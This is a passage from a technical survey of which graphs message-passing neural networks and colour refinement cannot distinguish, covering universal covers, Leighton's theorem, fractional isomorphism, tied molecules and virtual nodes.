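The tree does not record which of its points are copies of the same node. In the triangle, the walks 1–2–3–1 and 1–3–2–1 return to node 1. The corresponding walks in the hexagon, 1–2–3–4 and 1–6–5–4, end at the opposite node. Nodes 1 and 4 have the same feature, so the tree does not distinguish returning to the start from reaching a new node. Labeling the nodes A, B, C, A, B, C around the hexagon doesn't help, because opposite nodes still have the same label.

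The tree preserves the collection of walks. *Random Search Neural Networks for Efficient and Expressive Graph Learning* (2025) describes the paths from the bottom of the tree to the root as the walks that end at the root node, with repeats counted. Eight walks of length three start at each node in both the hexagon and the triangles, so these counts cannot separate the graphs. The number of length-three walks that return to their start would separate them, because it is zero for each hexagon node and two for each triangle node. It would also solve the triangle-counting task, since every triangle produces six such walks, one in each direction from each of its three nodes.

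Marking a node lets a network recognise where that node repeats in the tree. Wittig and colleagues define a variant of the tree in which one chosen node carries a special label. If node 1 is marked, the triangle's depth-3 tree has two marked nodes at the bottom, while the hexagon's has none there. Positions in space can also help a network recognise a repeated node.

### Walks that never turn back

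Most of the tree is redundant, because any walk can reverse its last step and the branches that do so add no information. Leaving them out gives the universal cover, which Krebs and Verbitsky define for a connected graph. Its points are the walks from a chosen node $x$ that never go straight back along the edge they just used. Two points are joined if one walk extends the other by a single step. The universal cover is always a tree, and it is infinite if the graph contains a cycle. Choosing a different starting node gives the same tree with a different root.

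A walk that starts at node 1 of the triangle and cannot turn back must go either 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 and so on, or 1, 3, 2, 1, 3, 2 and so on. These two infinite walks join at their starting point, so the universal cover is a path that is infinite in both directions. In the hexagon, the walks begin 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 1 and 1, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, and they form the same infinite path. Down to depth 10, this path has 21 nodes, while the computation tree has 2,047.

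For graphs without input features, Krebs and Verbitsky proved that two nodes have the same colour after $t$ rounds exactly when their universal covers agree down to depth $t$. The induction for computation trees doesn't carry over directly, because the branch below a neighbour $u$ in the universal cover omits the step back to the root and so is not the full tree of $u$. They close this gap by showing that the trees around a node and around its neighbours, all cut off at depth $t$, determine the node's own tree down to depth $t + 1$.

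More generally, a cover of $G$ is a graph $H$ with a map onto $G$ that matches the neighbours of each node of $H$ one to one with the neighbours of its image. The hexagon covers the triangle through the map that sends nodes 1 and 4 to A, 2 and 5 to B, and 3 and 6 to C. Each hexagon node's two neighbours then map to the two triangle nodes other than its own image. This map is the same as the earlier A, B, C labelling, which explains why those labels did not distinguish the graphs.

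### Leighton's theorem

Universal covers are usually infinite, which makes them awkward to compare. Leighton proved in 1982 that if two finite graphs have a common cover, they have a common finite cover. Bamberger (2022), in *A Topological characterisation of Weisfeiler-Leman equivalence classes*, restates the theorem in terms of colour refinement: two connected graphs have the same colour counts in every round if and only if they have the same number of nodes and a common finite cover.

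It is easy to prove that two graphs of the same size with a common finite connected cover have the same colour counts. Suppose a finite connected graph $H$ covers $G$. Each node of $H$ has the same colour in every round as its image in $G$, because their neighbours match one to one. The same number $d$ of nodes in $H$ map to each node of $G$, because $G$ is connected and the edges of $H$ pair the nodes that map to $v$ with those that map to any neighbour of $v$. Dividing the colour counts of $H$ by $d$ therefore gives those of $G$. If $H$ also covers $G'$, and $G'$ has as many nodes as $G$, then $d$ is the same for both graphs, so their colour counts are equal.

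The condition on size is needed because a sum readout can distinguish graphs that have the same universal cover but different numbers of nodes. The hexagon and a single triangle have the same universal cover, so all their nodes have equal features, but the sum adds six copies for the hexagon and three for the triangle. A mean readout gives the same result for both.

Bamberger also extends the theorem to graphs in several pieces. A message-passing network cannot tell two such graphs apart if their connected pieces can be sorted into matching groups, where all the pieces in two matching groups share a cover and both groups have the same total number of nodes. The running example needs only one group, since the hexagon has six nodes, the two triangles have six in total, and the hexagon is a common cover. A square and a hexagon don't cover each other, but a ring of 12 nodes covers both, going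 three times around the square and twice around the hexagon. The network therefore also cannot tell three squares from two hexagons, since both graphs have 12 nodes.

The theorem thus turns a statement about infinitely many rounds into one about a finite graph. That graph may be large, and *Two Generalisations of Leighton's Theorem* (Shepherd, 2019) computes upper bounds on its size. Leighton's proof also works for coloured graphs, as *On Leighton's graph covering theorem* (2009) makes explicit, so the theorem still applies when nodes have input features.

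Covers can also be used to construct graphs that message passing cannot tell apart. Bamberger takes $d$ copies of every node in a starting graph and, for each original edge, joins the copies of one end to the copies of the other in any one-to-one pairing. With two copies of a triangle, joining A1–B1–C1–A1 and A2–B2–C2–A2 gives two triangles. Joining C1 to A2 and C2 to A1 instead gives a hexagon, A1–B1–C1–A2–B2–C2–A1.

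Two connected graphs without cycles share a universal cover only if they are isomorphic, because each is its own universal cover. The carbon skeletons of 2-methylpentane and 3-methylpentane, for example, are not isomorphic, so they have different covers.

### How many layers are enough?

Before anyone asked this question about neural networks, researchers in distributed computing studied it for networks of identical, unnamed processors that can only exchange messages with their neighbours. No processor can get more information than its tree contains, so they wanted to know how deep they had to compare two trees to tell whether they differ. Norris proved in *Universal covers of graphs* (1995) that if the trees of two nodes in the same connected graph with $n$ nodes agree to depth $n - 1$, they agree at every depth, which improved the previous bound of $n^2$.

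For undirected graphs, Norris's bound follows from counting colours, since at most $n - 1$ rounds can split a class. Kiefer and McKay showed in *The Iteration Number of Colour Refinement* that, for most sizes, some graph needs all $n - 1$ rounds. Such graphs exist for $n = 12$ and for every $n \geq 10$ whose remainder on division by 18 is neither 6 nor 12. For the other sizes above 10, such as 24 and 30, the maximum is $n - 2$ or $n - 1$. Kiefer and de Mel (2025) proved in *A Classification of Long-Refinement Graphs for Colour Refinement* that no graph whose nodes all have two or three neighbours reaches $n - 1$ at those sizes.

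Kiefer and McKay list the following graph, which has 12 nodes and needs 11 rounds. The last column gives the round after which each node has a colour of its own.

| Node | Neighbours | Unique after round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10 | 9 |
| 4 | 1, 3, 5, 9, 11 | 10 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 11 | 10 |
| 6 | 3, 7, 8, 9, 11 | 8 |
| 7 | 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | 8 |
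| 8 | 5, 6, 7, 10, 11 | 11 |
| 9 | 4, 6, 7, 10, 11 | 11 |
| 10 | 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 | 7 |
| 11 | 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 | 7 |

Round 1 separates node 0, the only node with a single neighbour. Round 2 separates node 1, and round 3 splits the neighbours of node 1 from the rest. Every later round also splits just one class in two, and each split makes the next one possible. Nodes 8 and 9 are the last to be separated. Node 8 is joined to 5 and node 9 to 4, but this doesn't affect their colours until round 10 has separated 4 from 5.

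No two nodes in this graph are more than three steps apart, so after three layers every node has received information from every other. But even a network with ten layers must give nodes 8 and 9 the same feature. A rule of thumb that sets the number of layers to the diameter would fail here, because the information a node receives doesn't identify which nodes it came from.

Comparing nodes in two different graphs can take more rounds. Two graphs of $n$ nodes each have $2n$ nodes in total, so $2n - 1$ rounds are enough. Norris asked whether $n$ rounds would always be enough. Krebs and Verbitsky showed that they are not, by constructing pairs of graphs with nodes whose trees agree to depth $2n - 16\sqrt{n}$ but differ further down. This depth exceeds $n$ only when each graph has more than 256 nodes, and at 10,000 nodes it is 18,400.

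Separating two whole graphs never takes that long. Suppose the classes of $G$ stop splitting after round $s$, and the colour counts of $G$ and $H$ still agree after round $s + 1$. Then $G$ and $H$ contain the same colours as each other in each of these two rounds, and the number of colours has not grown. No class has split, even with the nodes of both graphs taken together, so the counts will agree in every later round. Since $s$ is at most $n - 1$, $n$ rounds are enough, and a program can stop one round after either graph has stabilised.

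| Comparison | Rounds that always suffice | Rounds that some examples need |
|---|---|---|
| Two nodes of one graph | $n - 1$ | $n - 1$ for infinitely many $n$ |
| Nodes of two graphs with $n$ nodes each | $2n - 1$ | more than $2n - 16\sqrt{n}$ |
| Two whole graphs with $n$ nodes each | $n$ | about $n - 8\sqrt{n}$ |

The last lower bound also comes from Krebs and Verbitsky. Kiefer and de Mel proved that no two graphs with $n \geq 3$ nodes first differ in round $n - 1$, but it is still unknown whether, for every $n$, some pair first differs in a round within a constant of $n$.

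These are worst cases. A path of $n$ nodes needs $(n-1)/2$ rounds, rounded down, because the difference between the ends and the middle moves inwards one node per round. Almost all large random graphs need only two rounds. *Colorful Talks with Graphs* (2026) reports three to four rounds for its synthetic graphs of 15 to 30 nodes, and three to five for 50-node graphs from Cora, a collection of papers linked by citations.

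Döring and Neuen (2026), in *The Classical Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm Stabilizes in O(n) Rounds*, proved that colouring pairs of nodes (2-WL) stops after at most $5(n - 1)$ rounds, even though a graph has $n^2$ ordered pairs. For a graph of 1,000 nodes, the limit is 4,995 rounds. The running time of 2-WL therefore comes mainly from the work per round.

### Why depth cannot break a stable tie

Once the classes of both graphs have stopped splitting, two nodes that still share a colour have isomorphic trees at every depth, so any message-passing network gives them equal features in every layer. If the graphs also have the same number of nodes of each colour, the readout receives equal multisets however many layers the network has, even if it uses the features from all layers at once.

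Extra layers can still help a network that does not yet separate all the nodes that colour refinement separates. The network may have fewer layers than the graph needs rounds, as with nodes 8 and 9 above, or its aggregation may lose distinctions that a later layer recovers. Cui and colleagues showed that a single round can take many layers when precision is limited. But extra layers cannot help any of these networks separate nodes that have the same stable colour.

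## Which non-isomorphic graphs share all their node features, and how common are they?

Colour refinement tests whether two graphs share all their node features, and Leighton's theorem describes such pairs through common covers. Two other descriptions, one a division of the nodes into classes and the other a matrix equation, are easier to check by hand.

### Equitable partitions

When colour refinement stops, two nodes of the same colour have the same number of neighbours of every colour, because otherwise another round would separate them. A division of the nodes into classes with this property is an equitable partition. All nodes in a class must also have the same input feature. The number of nodes in class $i$ is $n_i$, and each of them has $s_{ij}$ neighbours in class $j$.

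*Pebble Games and Linear Equations* (Grohe and Otto, 2012) calls the partitions of two graphs equivalent if their classes can be paired so that all the numbers $n_i$ and $s_{ij}$ agree. If the nodes have features, paired classes must also have the same feature. Colour refinement fails to separate two graphs exactly when they have equivalent equitable partitions.

If refinement fails to separate the graphs, their final colour classes are equivalent equitable partitions. For the converse, suppose the graphs have such partitions. Nodes in paired classes start with the same colour. A node of class $i$ in either graph has $s_{ij}$ neighbours in class $j$ for every $j$. So if nodes in paired classes have the same colour after some round, their neighbours' colours also match, and they have the same colour after the next round. Paired classes have equal sizes, so the colour counts never differ.

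In both the hexagon and the two triangles, all six nodes form one class with $s = 2$. The labels A, B, C from earlier give a finer equitable partition of both graphs, with three classes of two nodes, and each node has one neighbour in each of the other two classes. In the finest partition, every node is its own class, and two graphs whose finest partitions are equivalent are isomorphic. Colour refinement finds the coarsest equitable partition.

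### Fractional isomorphism

Let $A$ and $B$ be the adjacency matrices of two graphs with $n$ nodes each. An isomorphism is a permutation matrix $X$ with

$$AX = XB,$$

where $X_{ab} = 1$ if node $a$ of the first graph corresponds to node $b$ of the second. Nobody knows an algorithm that finds such a matrix in polynomial time for all graphs. The problem becomes much easier if the entries of $X$ can be fractions. The matrix then only has to be doubly stochastic, meaning that its entries are non-negative and every row and column adds up to 1. Linear programming can find such a matrix, or show that none exists, in polynomial time. Two graphs that have one are fractionally isomorphic, and Tinhofer proved that colour refinement fails to separate two graphs exactly when they are fractionally isomorphic.

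For the hexagon and the triangles, we can match every hexagon node equally to every triangle node by setting each entry of $X$ to 1/6. Each entry of $AX$ is then the sum of 1/6 over a hexagon node's two neighbours, and each entry of $XB$ is the same sum over a triangle node's two neighbours, so both are 1/3. If the nodes have the labels A, B and C, $X$ may only match nodes with the same label, so we set those entries to 1/2 and the rest to 0. Both products then have 1/2 where the hexagon node and the triangle node have different labels, and 0 where they have the same label.

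The same construction works for any pair of equivalent equitable partitions. Set $X_{ab} = 1/n_i$ if $a$ and $b$ both lie in class $i$, and 0 if their classes differ. For $a$ in class $i$ and $b$ in class $j$,

$$(AX)_{ab} = \frac{s_{ij}}{n_j}, \qquad (XB)_{ab} = \frac{s_{ji}}{n_i}.$$

These are equal because $n_i s_{ij}$ and $n_j s_{ji}$ both count the edges between the two classes (or, if $i = j$, are the same expression).

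For the converse, Grohe and Otto start from a doubly stochastic $X$ with $AX = XB$. Both adjacency matrices are symmetric, so transposing the equation gives $X^\top A = BX^\top$, and therefore

$$AXX^\top = XBX^\top = XX^\top A.$$

Let $Z = XX^\top$. Multiplying a vector by $Z$ replaces the value at each node with a weighted average. Put two nodes in the same class if a chain of nonzero entries of $Z$ links them. Averaging leaves a vector unchanged only if it is constant on each class, since the largest value in a class stays the same only if every value averaged with it is equally large. Let $d_j$ be the vector with 1 on class $j$ and 0 elsewhere. Then $Z(Ad_j) = A(Zd_j) = Ad_j$, so $Ad_j$ is also constant on each class. The entry of $Ad_j$ at a node is its number of neighbours in class $j$, so the partition is equitable. The matrix $X^\top X$ gives an equivalent partition of the second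 graph.

*Quotient graphs and stochastic matrices* (2024) extends the equation to graphs of different sizes. The matrix no longer has to be square, but all its rows must have the same sum, and all its columns must have the same sum. If a solution exists, all the node features match. For the hexagon and a single triangle, a 6 × 3 matrix of ones works, because every entry of both products is 2.

### Regular graphs

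A graph is regular if all its nodes have the same degree. If the nodes also start with the same feature, they form a single class, so any two non-isomorphic regular graphs with $n$ nodes of degree $d$ share all their node features. The matrix with every entry equal to $1/n$ solves the equation for any such pair. For example, a message-passing network gives the same output for all 510,489 connected graphs with 20 nodes, each of degree three.

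*Graph Isomorphism, Color Refinement, and Compactness* (Arvind, Köbler and colleagues, 2015) quotes a theorem of Johnson that a regular graph with $n$ nodes of degree $d$ is the only one with that $n$ and $d$ exactly when $d$ is 0, 1, $n - 2$ or $n - 1$, or the graph is the five-node ring. These cases include every regular graph with five or fewer nodes, so the smallest regular graphs that message passing cannot tell apart have six nodes. The degree-two pair is a hexagon and two separate triangles, and the degree-three pair is the triangular prism and the graph in which each of three nodes is joined to each of three others. Only the prism can be drawn without crossing edges, so message passing cannot decide whether a graph is planar.

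*A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks* (Sato, 2020) gives the example of dodecahedrane and decaprismane, two molecules with 20 carbon atoms each. The carbons in dodecahedrane form a dodecahedron. Those in decaprismane form two stacked ten-membered rings, with a bond between each pair of facing atoms. In both molecules, every carbon is bonded to three other carbons and one hydrogen, so the graphs still share all their node features when they include the hydrogens.

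Such ties also affect optimisation problems. An integer program can be represented as a graph whose nodes are its variables and constraints. *A Weisfeiler-Leman Characterization of Global-Attention Graph Transformers for Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2026) constructs pairs of these graphs in which all nodes have the same degree, but one graph is connected and the other has $k$ separate pieces. A message-passing network therefore cannot determine whether a program splits into $k$ independent problems.

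### Decalin and bicyclopentyl

Graphs that share all their node features don't have to be regular. Decalin has two six-membered carbon rings that share a bond, while bicyclopentyl has two five-membered rings joined by a bond. Both have the formula C₁₀H₁₈ and eleven carbon–carbon bonds. In each molecule, two junction carbons have three carbon neighbours, four inner carbons are next to a junction, and four outer carbons are not.

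| Class | Carbons in the class | Junction neighbours | Inner neighbours | Outer neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Inner | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Outer | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Round 1 of colour refinement separates the junction carbons from the rest, round 2 separates the inner from the outer ones, and round 3 splits nothing. Hydrogens and bond types don't help, since each junction carbon has one hydrogen, every other carbon has two, and all the bonds are single.

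Decalin and bicyclopentyl each contain two chains of the form inner–outer–outer–inner. In decalin, each chain connects the two junction carbons, while in bicyclopentyl it starts and ends at the same one. Swapping the ends of two bonds between junction and inner carbons turns decalin into bicyclopentyl without changing any carbon's neighbour counts.

Arvind and colleagues prove that replacing the edges inside a final colour class with those of any other regular graph of the same degree preserves every node's colour. Each node in the class still has the same number of neighbours there, and those neighbours all share a colour, so refinement proceeds exactly as before. Rearranging the edges between two classes also preserves the colours, as long as each node keeps its number of neighbours in the other class. When the new graph is not isomorphic to the original, the two form a non-isomorphic pair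 that colour refinement cannot tell apart.

Even molecules with seven heavy atoms (atoms other than hydrogen) can tie. *One molecule, many outputs; many molecules, one output* (Naik and Krishnan, 2026) searched all graphs with up to seven atoms that fitted its rules for molecules and found six tied pairs. One pair is 7-azabicyclo[2.2.1]heptane, which is the hexagon with a nitrogen bonded to two opposite carbons, and dicyclopropylamine, which is the two triangles with a nitrogen bonded to one carbon of each.

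A graph is called amenable if no non-isomorphic graph shares all its node features. The edges inside each colour class of an amenable graph must form a graph completely determined by its size and degree. Only a few graphs qualify, such as those with no edges, all possible edges or separate pairs. Decalin meets this condition but fails another on how the classes connect. Its two junction carbons are bonded to a class of four carbons, which are bonded to another class of four whose nodes are joined in pairs. This allows the swap above. Arvind and colleagues turned the full list of conditions into a test that takes time proportional to $(n + m)\log n$ for a graph with $n$ nodes and $m$ edges.

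### What a network therefore cannot decide

Message passing cannot compute any property on which two tied graphs differ. Garg and colleagues list seven such properties, and the examples above cover all of them. In the table, the radius is the smallest number of steps in which some node can reach every other node, and a clique is a group of nodes that are all neighbours.

| Property | Tied pair | Values |
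|---|---|---|
| Length of the shortest cycle | Decalin, bicyclopentyl | 6, 5 |
| Length of the longest cycle | Decalin, bicyclopentyl | 10, 5 |
| Number of cycles | Decalin, bicyclopentyl | 3, 2 |
| Two cycles share an edge | Decalin, bicyclopentyl | Yes, no |
| Diameter | Decaprismane, dodecahedrane | 6, 5 |
| Radius | Decaprismane, dodecahedrane | 6, 5 |
| Contains a clique of three nodes | Hexagon, two triangles | No, yes |

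Decalin has three cycles because its outer edge also forms a ring of ten atoms. For larger cliques, we can compare two separate cliques of $k$ nodes with a graph of two groups of $k$ nodes, where each node is joined only to $k - 1$ nodes of the other group. Every node in both graphs has degree $k - 1$, but the second graph contains no triangle and so no larger clique. For $k = 3$ this is the running example, and for $k = 4$ the second graph is a cube.

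Garg and colleagues use other pairs of graphs, including one that compares two separate squares with an octagon. They prove that message-passing networks can still fail to determine each of the seven properties even if each node numbers its own edges.

Simple measurements of the whole graph can separate some of these pairs. *Breaking the Limits of Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2021) computes the largest eigenvalue of the normalised Laplacian, $I - D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of node degrees. This eigenvalue is 2 for decalin and 1.8418 for bicyclopentyl. For a connected graph, it is 2 exactly when every cycle has an even length, so bicyclopentyl's five-membered rings give it a lower value.

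### Trees and random graphs

Edmonds proved that colour refinement distinguishes every tree from every graph that is not isomorphic to it. Two connected, non-isomorphic molecular graphs can therefore share all their node features only if both contain a ring.

Ties are also extremely rare among random graphs. Suppose each pair of $n$ nodes is joined independently with probability 1/2. Babai, Erdős and Selkow proved in 1980 that, with probability approaching 1 as $n$ grows, colour refinement gives every node its own colour within two rounds. Such a graph cannot tie with a non-isomorphic graph, because any graph with the same colour counts also has one node of each colour. Each colour determines the colours of the node's neighbours, so matching the nodes by colour is an isomorphism.

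In this dense model, a node has about $n/2$ neighbours, whereas a carbon atom has at most four. *Smoothed analysis for graph isomorphism* (2024) extends the result to sparser random graphs. With high probability, colour refinement identifies the graph at every density except those at which the average number of neighbours stays roughly constant as the graph grows. At those densities, it fails only because of connected pieces with exactly one cycle, such as a hexagon or a triangle.

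Random regular graphs behave in the opposite way, because without initial features, refinement cannot distinguish any two of the same size and degree. But *Canonical labelling of random regular graphs* (2026) proves that if the nodes start with at least two colours, however distributed, refinement almost always gives every node its own colour. The theorem applies when both the degree and the number of non-neighbours per node grow with the graph, so it does not cover molecules.

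### How often ties occur in datasets

Zopf (2022), in *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need*, counted the graphs that colour refinement cannot tell apart in eleven datasets then used to compare graph networks. DD, ENZYMES and PROTEINS contain proteins, and MUTAG, NCI1 and NCI109 contain small molecules. COLLAB and the two IMDB datasets record who worked with whom, and the REDDIT datasets record online discussions. Zopf treated isomorphic copies as one graph and counted a graph as "identified" if colour refinement separated it from all the others in its dataset. The accuracy limit is the highest accuracy any classifier could reach on the dataset if it had to give the same answer for all graphs with the same colour counts.

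| Dataset | Graphs | Identified after 1 round (%) | Identified after 3 rounds (%) | Accuracy limit after 3 rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD | 1,178 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ENZYMES | 600 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| PROTEINS | 1,113 | 100 | 100 | 99.73 |
| MUTAG | 188 | 32.32 | 96.34 | 100 |
| NCI1 | 4,110 | 94.18 | 100 | 99.83 |
| NCI109 | 4,127 | 94.91 | 100 | 99.88 |
| COLLAB | 5,000 | 100 | 100 | 97.98 |
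| IMDB-B | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 88.60 |
| IMDB-M | 1,500 | 100 | 100 | 63.27 |
| REDDIT-B | 2,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| REDDIT-M-5K | 4,999 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

After three rounds, only MUTAG still had unidentified graphs, about six of them. They did not lower the accuracy limit, since graphs with equal colour counts belonged to the same class. The limit for IMDB-M is low because some isomorphic graphs in the dataset have different class labels, not because non-isomorphic graphs share colour counts. Only 19% of its graphs have no isomorphic copy in the dataset. No network that ignores node order could exceed this limit, however expressive it was.

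A much larger count from 2026 gave a similar result. Naik and Krishnan ran colour refinement on 232,191 drug-like molecules from the MOSES collection, using elements and bond types as labels, and it separated all 27 billion pairs. However, their selection rules excluded fused aromatic rings and any molecule in which every atom has a symmetric counterpart. The second rule excludes both decalin and bicyclopentyl, so the sample left out some of the molecules that colour refinement is least likely to separate.

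### Does the limit matter in practice?

Zopf concluded that expressiveness does not limit message-passing networks on standard datasets, and that when a more expressive network scores higher, it is probably for another reason. The training results support this. With one layer, the Graph Isomorphism Network fitted 76.18% of COLLAB and 57.33% of REDDIT-M-5K, although the limits after one round were 97.98% and 100%, so most of the shortfall came from the network or its training. *Graph Representational Learning* (2025) points to tasks on which models that ignore the edges outperform sophisticated graph networks.

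Networks can also fail to tell apart graphs whose node features differ. Loukas (2020), in *How hard is to distinguish graphs with graph neural networks?*, measured how much information a network can pass between two parts of a graph. This capacity depends on the network's depth, its message size and the number of edges between the parts. It must grow at least in proportion to $n$ for the network to identify every tree with $n$ nodes, and in proportion to $n^2$ for connected graphs in general. In experiments with 420 networks on 12 tasks, accuracy depended strongly on capacity.

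The main counterexample is ring counting in molecules. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) argues that a shortage of data limits many node-classification tasks more than expressiveness does, but that the 1-WL bound is the limiting factor for molecular properties that depend on counting rings. Ring sizes are harder to determine than the number of rings. In a connected molecule, the number of independent rings is the number of bonds minus the number of atoms plus one, which a sum readout can compute. Decalin and bicyclopentyl each have two rings, but the network cannot tell whether those rings have five or six atoms.

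This difficulty remains even in a dataset without ties. If all the training molecules have different colour counts, a network can in principle assign the correct ring sizes to each of them. But no rule based on colour counts gives the correct ring sizes for every molecule, so what the network learns may fail on new ones. *Distance-Restricted Folklore Weisfeiler-Leman GNNs with Provable Cycle Counting Power* (2023) tested a network that can count cycles because it colours pairs of nearby nodes. The network ranked first or second on 11 of the 12 properties in QM9. This result is consistent with the ring-counting argument, but the network also differed from its competitors in other ways.

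Counting ties also misses pairs that a network separates only slightly. Sverdlov therefore asks for a network $F$ whose outputs satisfy

$$c\,\rho(G, H) \leq \lVert F(G) - F(H) \rVert \leq C\,\rho(G, H)$$

for fixed positive constants $c$ and $C$, where $\rho$ is a distance between graphs. One suitable distance measures how close a doubly stochastic matrix can come to solving $AX = XB$. It is zero for the hexagon and the triangles, so $F$ must give them equal outputs, but it keeps the outputs for other pairs from being arbitrarily close. Sverdlov's network with this property, FSW-GNN, solved two tasks that required carrying information up to 15 steps with 100% accuracy, while standard networks deteriorated as the distance grew.

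Naik and Krishnan found that quantum circuits whose wiring follows the molecular graph can also give identical or nearly identical outputs for different molecules. Their simplest circuits gave identical outputs for 1,988 pairs of MOSES molecules that colour refinement can separate. Three modified designs separated every pair, but the median distance between the output states was still below $10^{-7}$ on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.04 for ordinary pairs of isomers. In a test on seven pairs from another dataset, training moved the outputs for ordinary isomers further apart, but not the outputs for pairs that had previously been identical.

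A network that can separate graphs may still predict poorly on new ones. Franks, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Weisfeiler-Leman at the margin*, proved that for some data distributions, colour refinement separates every pair of graphs with different class labels, yet no classifier does better than chance outside the training set. Earlier work showed that the more graphs a network can distinguish, the larger its VC dimension, which is the greatest number of examples that a model can fit under every possible assignment of classes. Models with a large VC dimension generally need more data to generalise, so this result suggested that extra expressive power should make generalisation worse.

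Franks and colleagues explain why more expressive networks still often predict better. Suppose the feature vectors of all the graphs lie in a ball of radius $r$, and a gap of width $2\lambda$ separates the two classes, where $\lambda$ is called the margin. The VC dimension of classifiers with this margin is on the order of $r^2/\lambda^2$, however many features there are. Doubling the margin without changing the radius divides $r^2/\lambda^2$ by four. Extra structural information helps if it widens the gap enough to outweigh any increase in the radius.

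For example, suppose the task is to detect triangles and each node's extra feature is the number of triangles that contain it. Counting the nodes in zero triangles and the nodes in one gives the vector (6, 0) for the hexagon and (0, 6) for the two triangles. The distance between these vectors is about 8.5, whereas without the extra feature it is zero. If the task depended only on the number of nodes, the two graphs would belong to the same class, but the feature would still move them apart. This could increase the radius without widening the gap between classes.

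## Does an added node break a tie when there is no geometry?

A triangle count is one way to give a network information that colour refinement lacks. Another is to add auxiliary nodes, which represent nothing in the data. The most common kind is the virtual node, which is connected to every original node. Gilmer and colleagues used one in their message-passing framework, and it is now a standard option in software. PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.transforms.VirtualNode* gives the new node a feature vector of zeros and its edges special types, one for each direction.

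### One node joined to every other

If colour refinement cannot separate two graphs, adding a marked virtual node to each does not change that. To prove this, let $G$ and $H$ be two such graphs. They have equivalent equitable partitions, which means we can pair their classes so that the class sizes $n_i$ and the neighbour counts $s_{ij}$ agree. We add a virtual node $z$ to each graph and put it in a class of its own.

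- A node in class $i$ still has $s_{ij}$ neighbours in each old class $j$, and now has one neighbour in the new class.
- The node $z$ has $n_i$ neighbours in each old class $i$, and none in the new class.

All these numbers are the same in both graphs. The enlarged partitions are therefore equitable and equivalent, so colour refinement still cannot separate the graphs. The special edge types don't help, because an edge has such a type exactly when one of its ends is $z$. Separate update functions for $z$ don't help either, since a single shared function could use the mark on $z$ to treat $z$ differently.

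The matrix equation $AX = XB$ gives the same result. If a doubly stochastic $X$ solves it for $G$ and $H$, then $X$ with an added row and column that match $z$ only to $z$ solves it for the enlarged graphs, because every row and column of $X$ sums to 1.

A virtual node creates no new ties, because a network can give the messages from $z$ a weight of zero. With enough layers, networks with and without a virtual node therefore separate the same pairs of graphs.

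In the running example, the virtual node turns the hexagon into a wheel with six spokes and the two triangles into two tetrahedra that share a corner. We reuse the earlier update, in which each node doubles its own feature and adds its neighbours' features. The original nodes start at 1 and the virtual node at 0.

| Graph | Original nodes, layer 1 | Virtual node, layer 1 | Original nodes, layer 2 | Virtual node, layer 2 |
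|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexagon | 4 | 6 | 22 | 36 |
| Two triangles | 4 | 6 | 22 | 36 |
| One triangle | 4 | 3 | 19 | 18 |

The first two rows agree, and they would agree for any other weights and at any depth.

Adding more virtual nodes does not break the tie either. After the first one is added, the enlarged graphs still have equivalent equitable partitions, so the same argument applies to each further node. *Escaping Oversquashing* (Marcoccia, 2026) proves that virtual nodes with the same initial state and shared update functions have identical states at every layer, so together they store no more than one node would. *Short-Range Oversquashing* avoids this redundancy by giving each virtual node its own small network, but the ties remain because each virtual node still connects to every node in the graph.

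### What the virtual node changes

The added node makes one real difference, shown in the last row of the table. After two layers, the hexagon's nodes have the value 22 and a single triangle's nodes have the value 19, whereas without the added node they would all have the same value. They differ because each node's feature now depends on the whole graph. In general, two nodes in different graphs can have identical computation trees and still get different features if the colour counts of their graphs differ.

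Within a single graph, the virtual node sends every node the same message, so it cannot separate two nodes that would otherwise share a colour. It also doesn't reduce the number of layers needed to separate nodes that would get different colours. In Kiefer and McKay's 12-node graph, nodes 8 and 9 still take 11 layers to separate, even though the virtual node puts every pair of nodes at most two steps apart.

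With a virtual node, information about distant parts of the graph does arrive sooner. Suppose a chain of 30 atoms ends in either oxygen or nitrogen, and the network has to predict a property of the atom at the opposite end. The difference takes 29 layers to travel along the bonds, but only two through the virtual node. Likewise, a node can obtain the average of all the features in the graph within two layers, whereas an ordinary network needs a number of layers proportional to the graph's diameter.

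Message passing also compresses information, because the number of nodes whose information reaches a given node can grow exponentially with depth while its feature vector stays the same size. This is called oversquashing. In *Understanding Virtual Nodes*, Southern, Di Giovanni and colleagues (2024) use the commute time $\tau(i,j)$, the average number of steps a random walk takes to go from $i$ to $j$ and back, to measure how much a virtual node relieves oversquashing. They adapt an earlier theorem that networks with bounded weights need at least $\tau(i,j)/8$ layers to compute some functions that depend strongly on the interaction between $i$ and $j$.

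Let $\lambda_\ell$ and $v_\ell$ be the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian $D - A$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees. For a connected graph with $n$ nodes and $m$ edges,

$$\tau(i,j) = 2m \sum_{\ell \geq 1} \frac{(v_\ell(i) - v_\ell(j))^2}{\lambda_\ell}, \qquad \tau_{\mathrm{vn}}(i,j) = 2(m+n) \sum_{\ell \geq 1} \frac{(v_\ell(i) - v_\ell(j))^2}{\lambda_\ell + 1}.$$

The virtual node adds 1 to each nonzero eigenvalue, which shortens the commute, but it also adds $n$ edges that the walk can take, which lengthens it. For opposite nodes of a 30-node ring, the first effect is much larger, so the commute time falls from 450 to about 107, and the lower bound on depth falls from 57 layers to 14. For opposite nodes of the hexagon, the commute time rises from 18 to 19.2. Southern and colleagues computed the average change in commute time for 100 graphs from four datasets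 of peptides, small molecules and images, and found that it was usually negative.

These effects can improve predictions without breaking a tie. On ogbg-molpcba, a benchmark for predicting many biological activities of molecules, Southern and colleagues list a score of 22.66 for the Graph Isomorphism Network and 27.03 for the same network with a virtual node. On ogbg-molhiv, a second molecular benchmark, the score rose only from 75.58 to 77.07, a gain about the size of the variation between runs.

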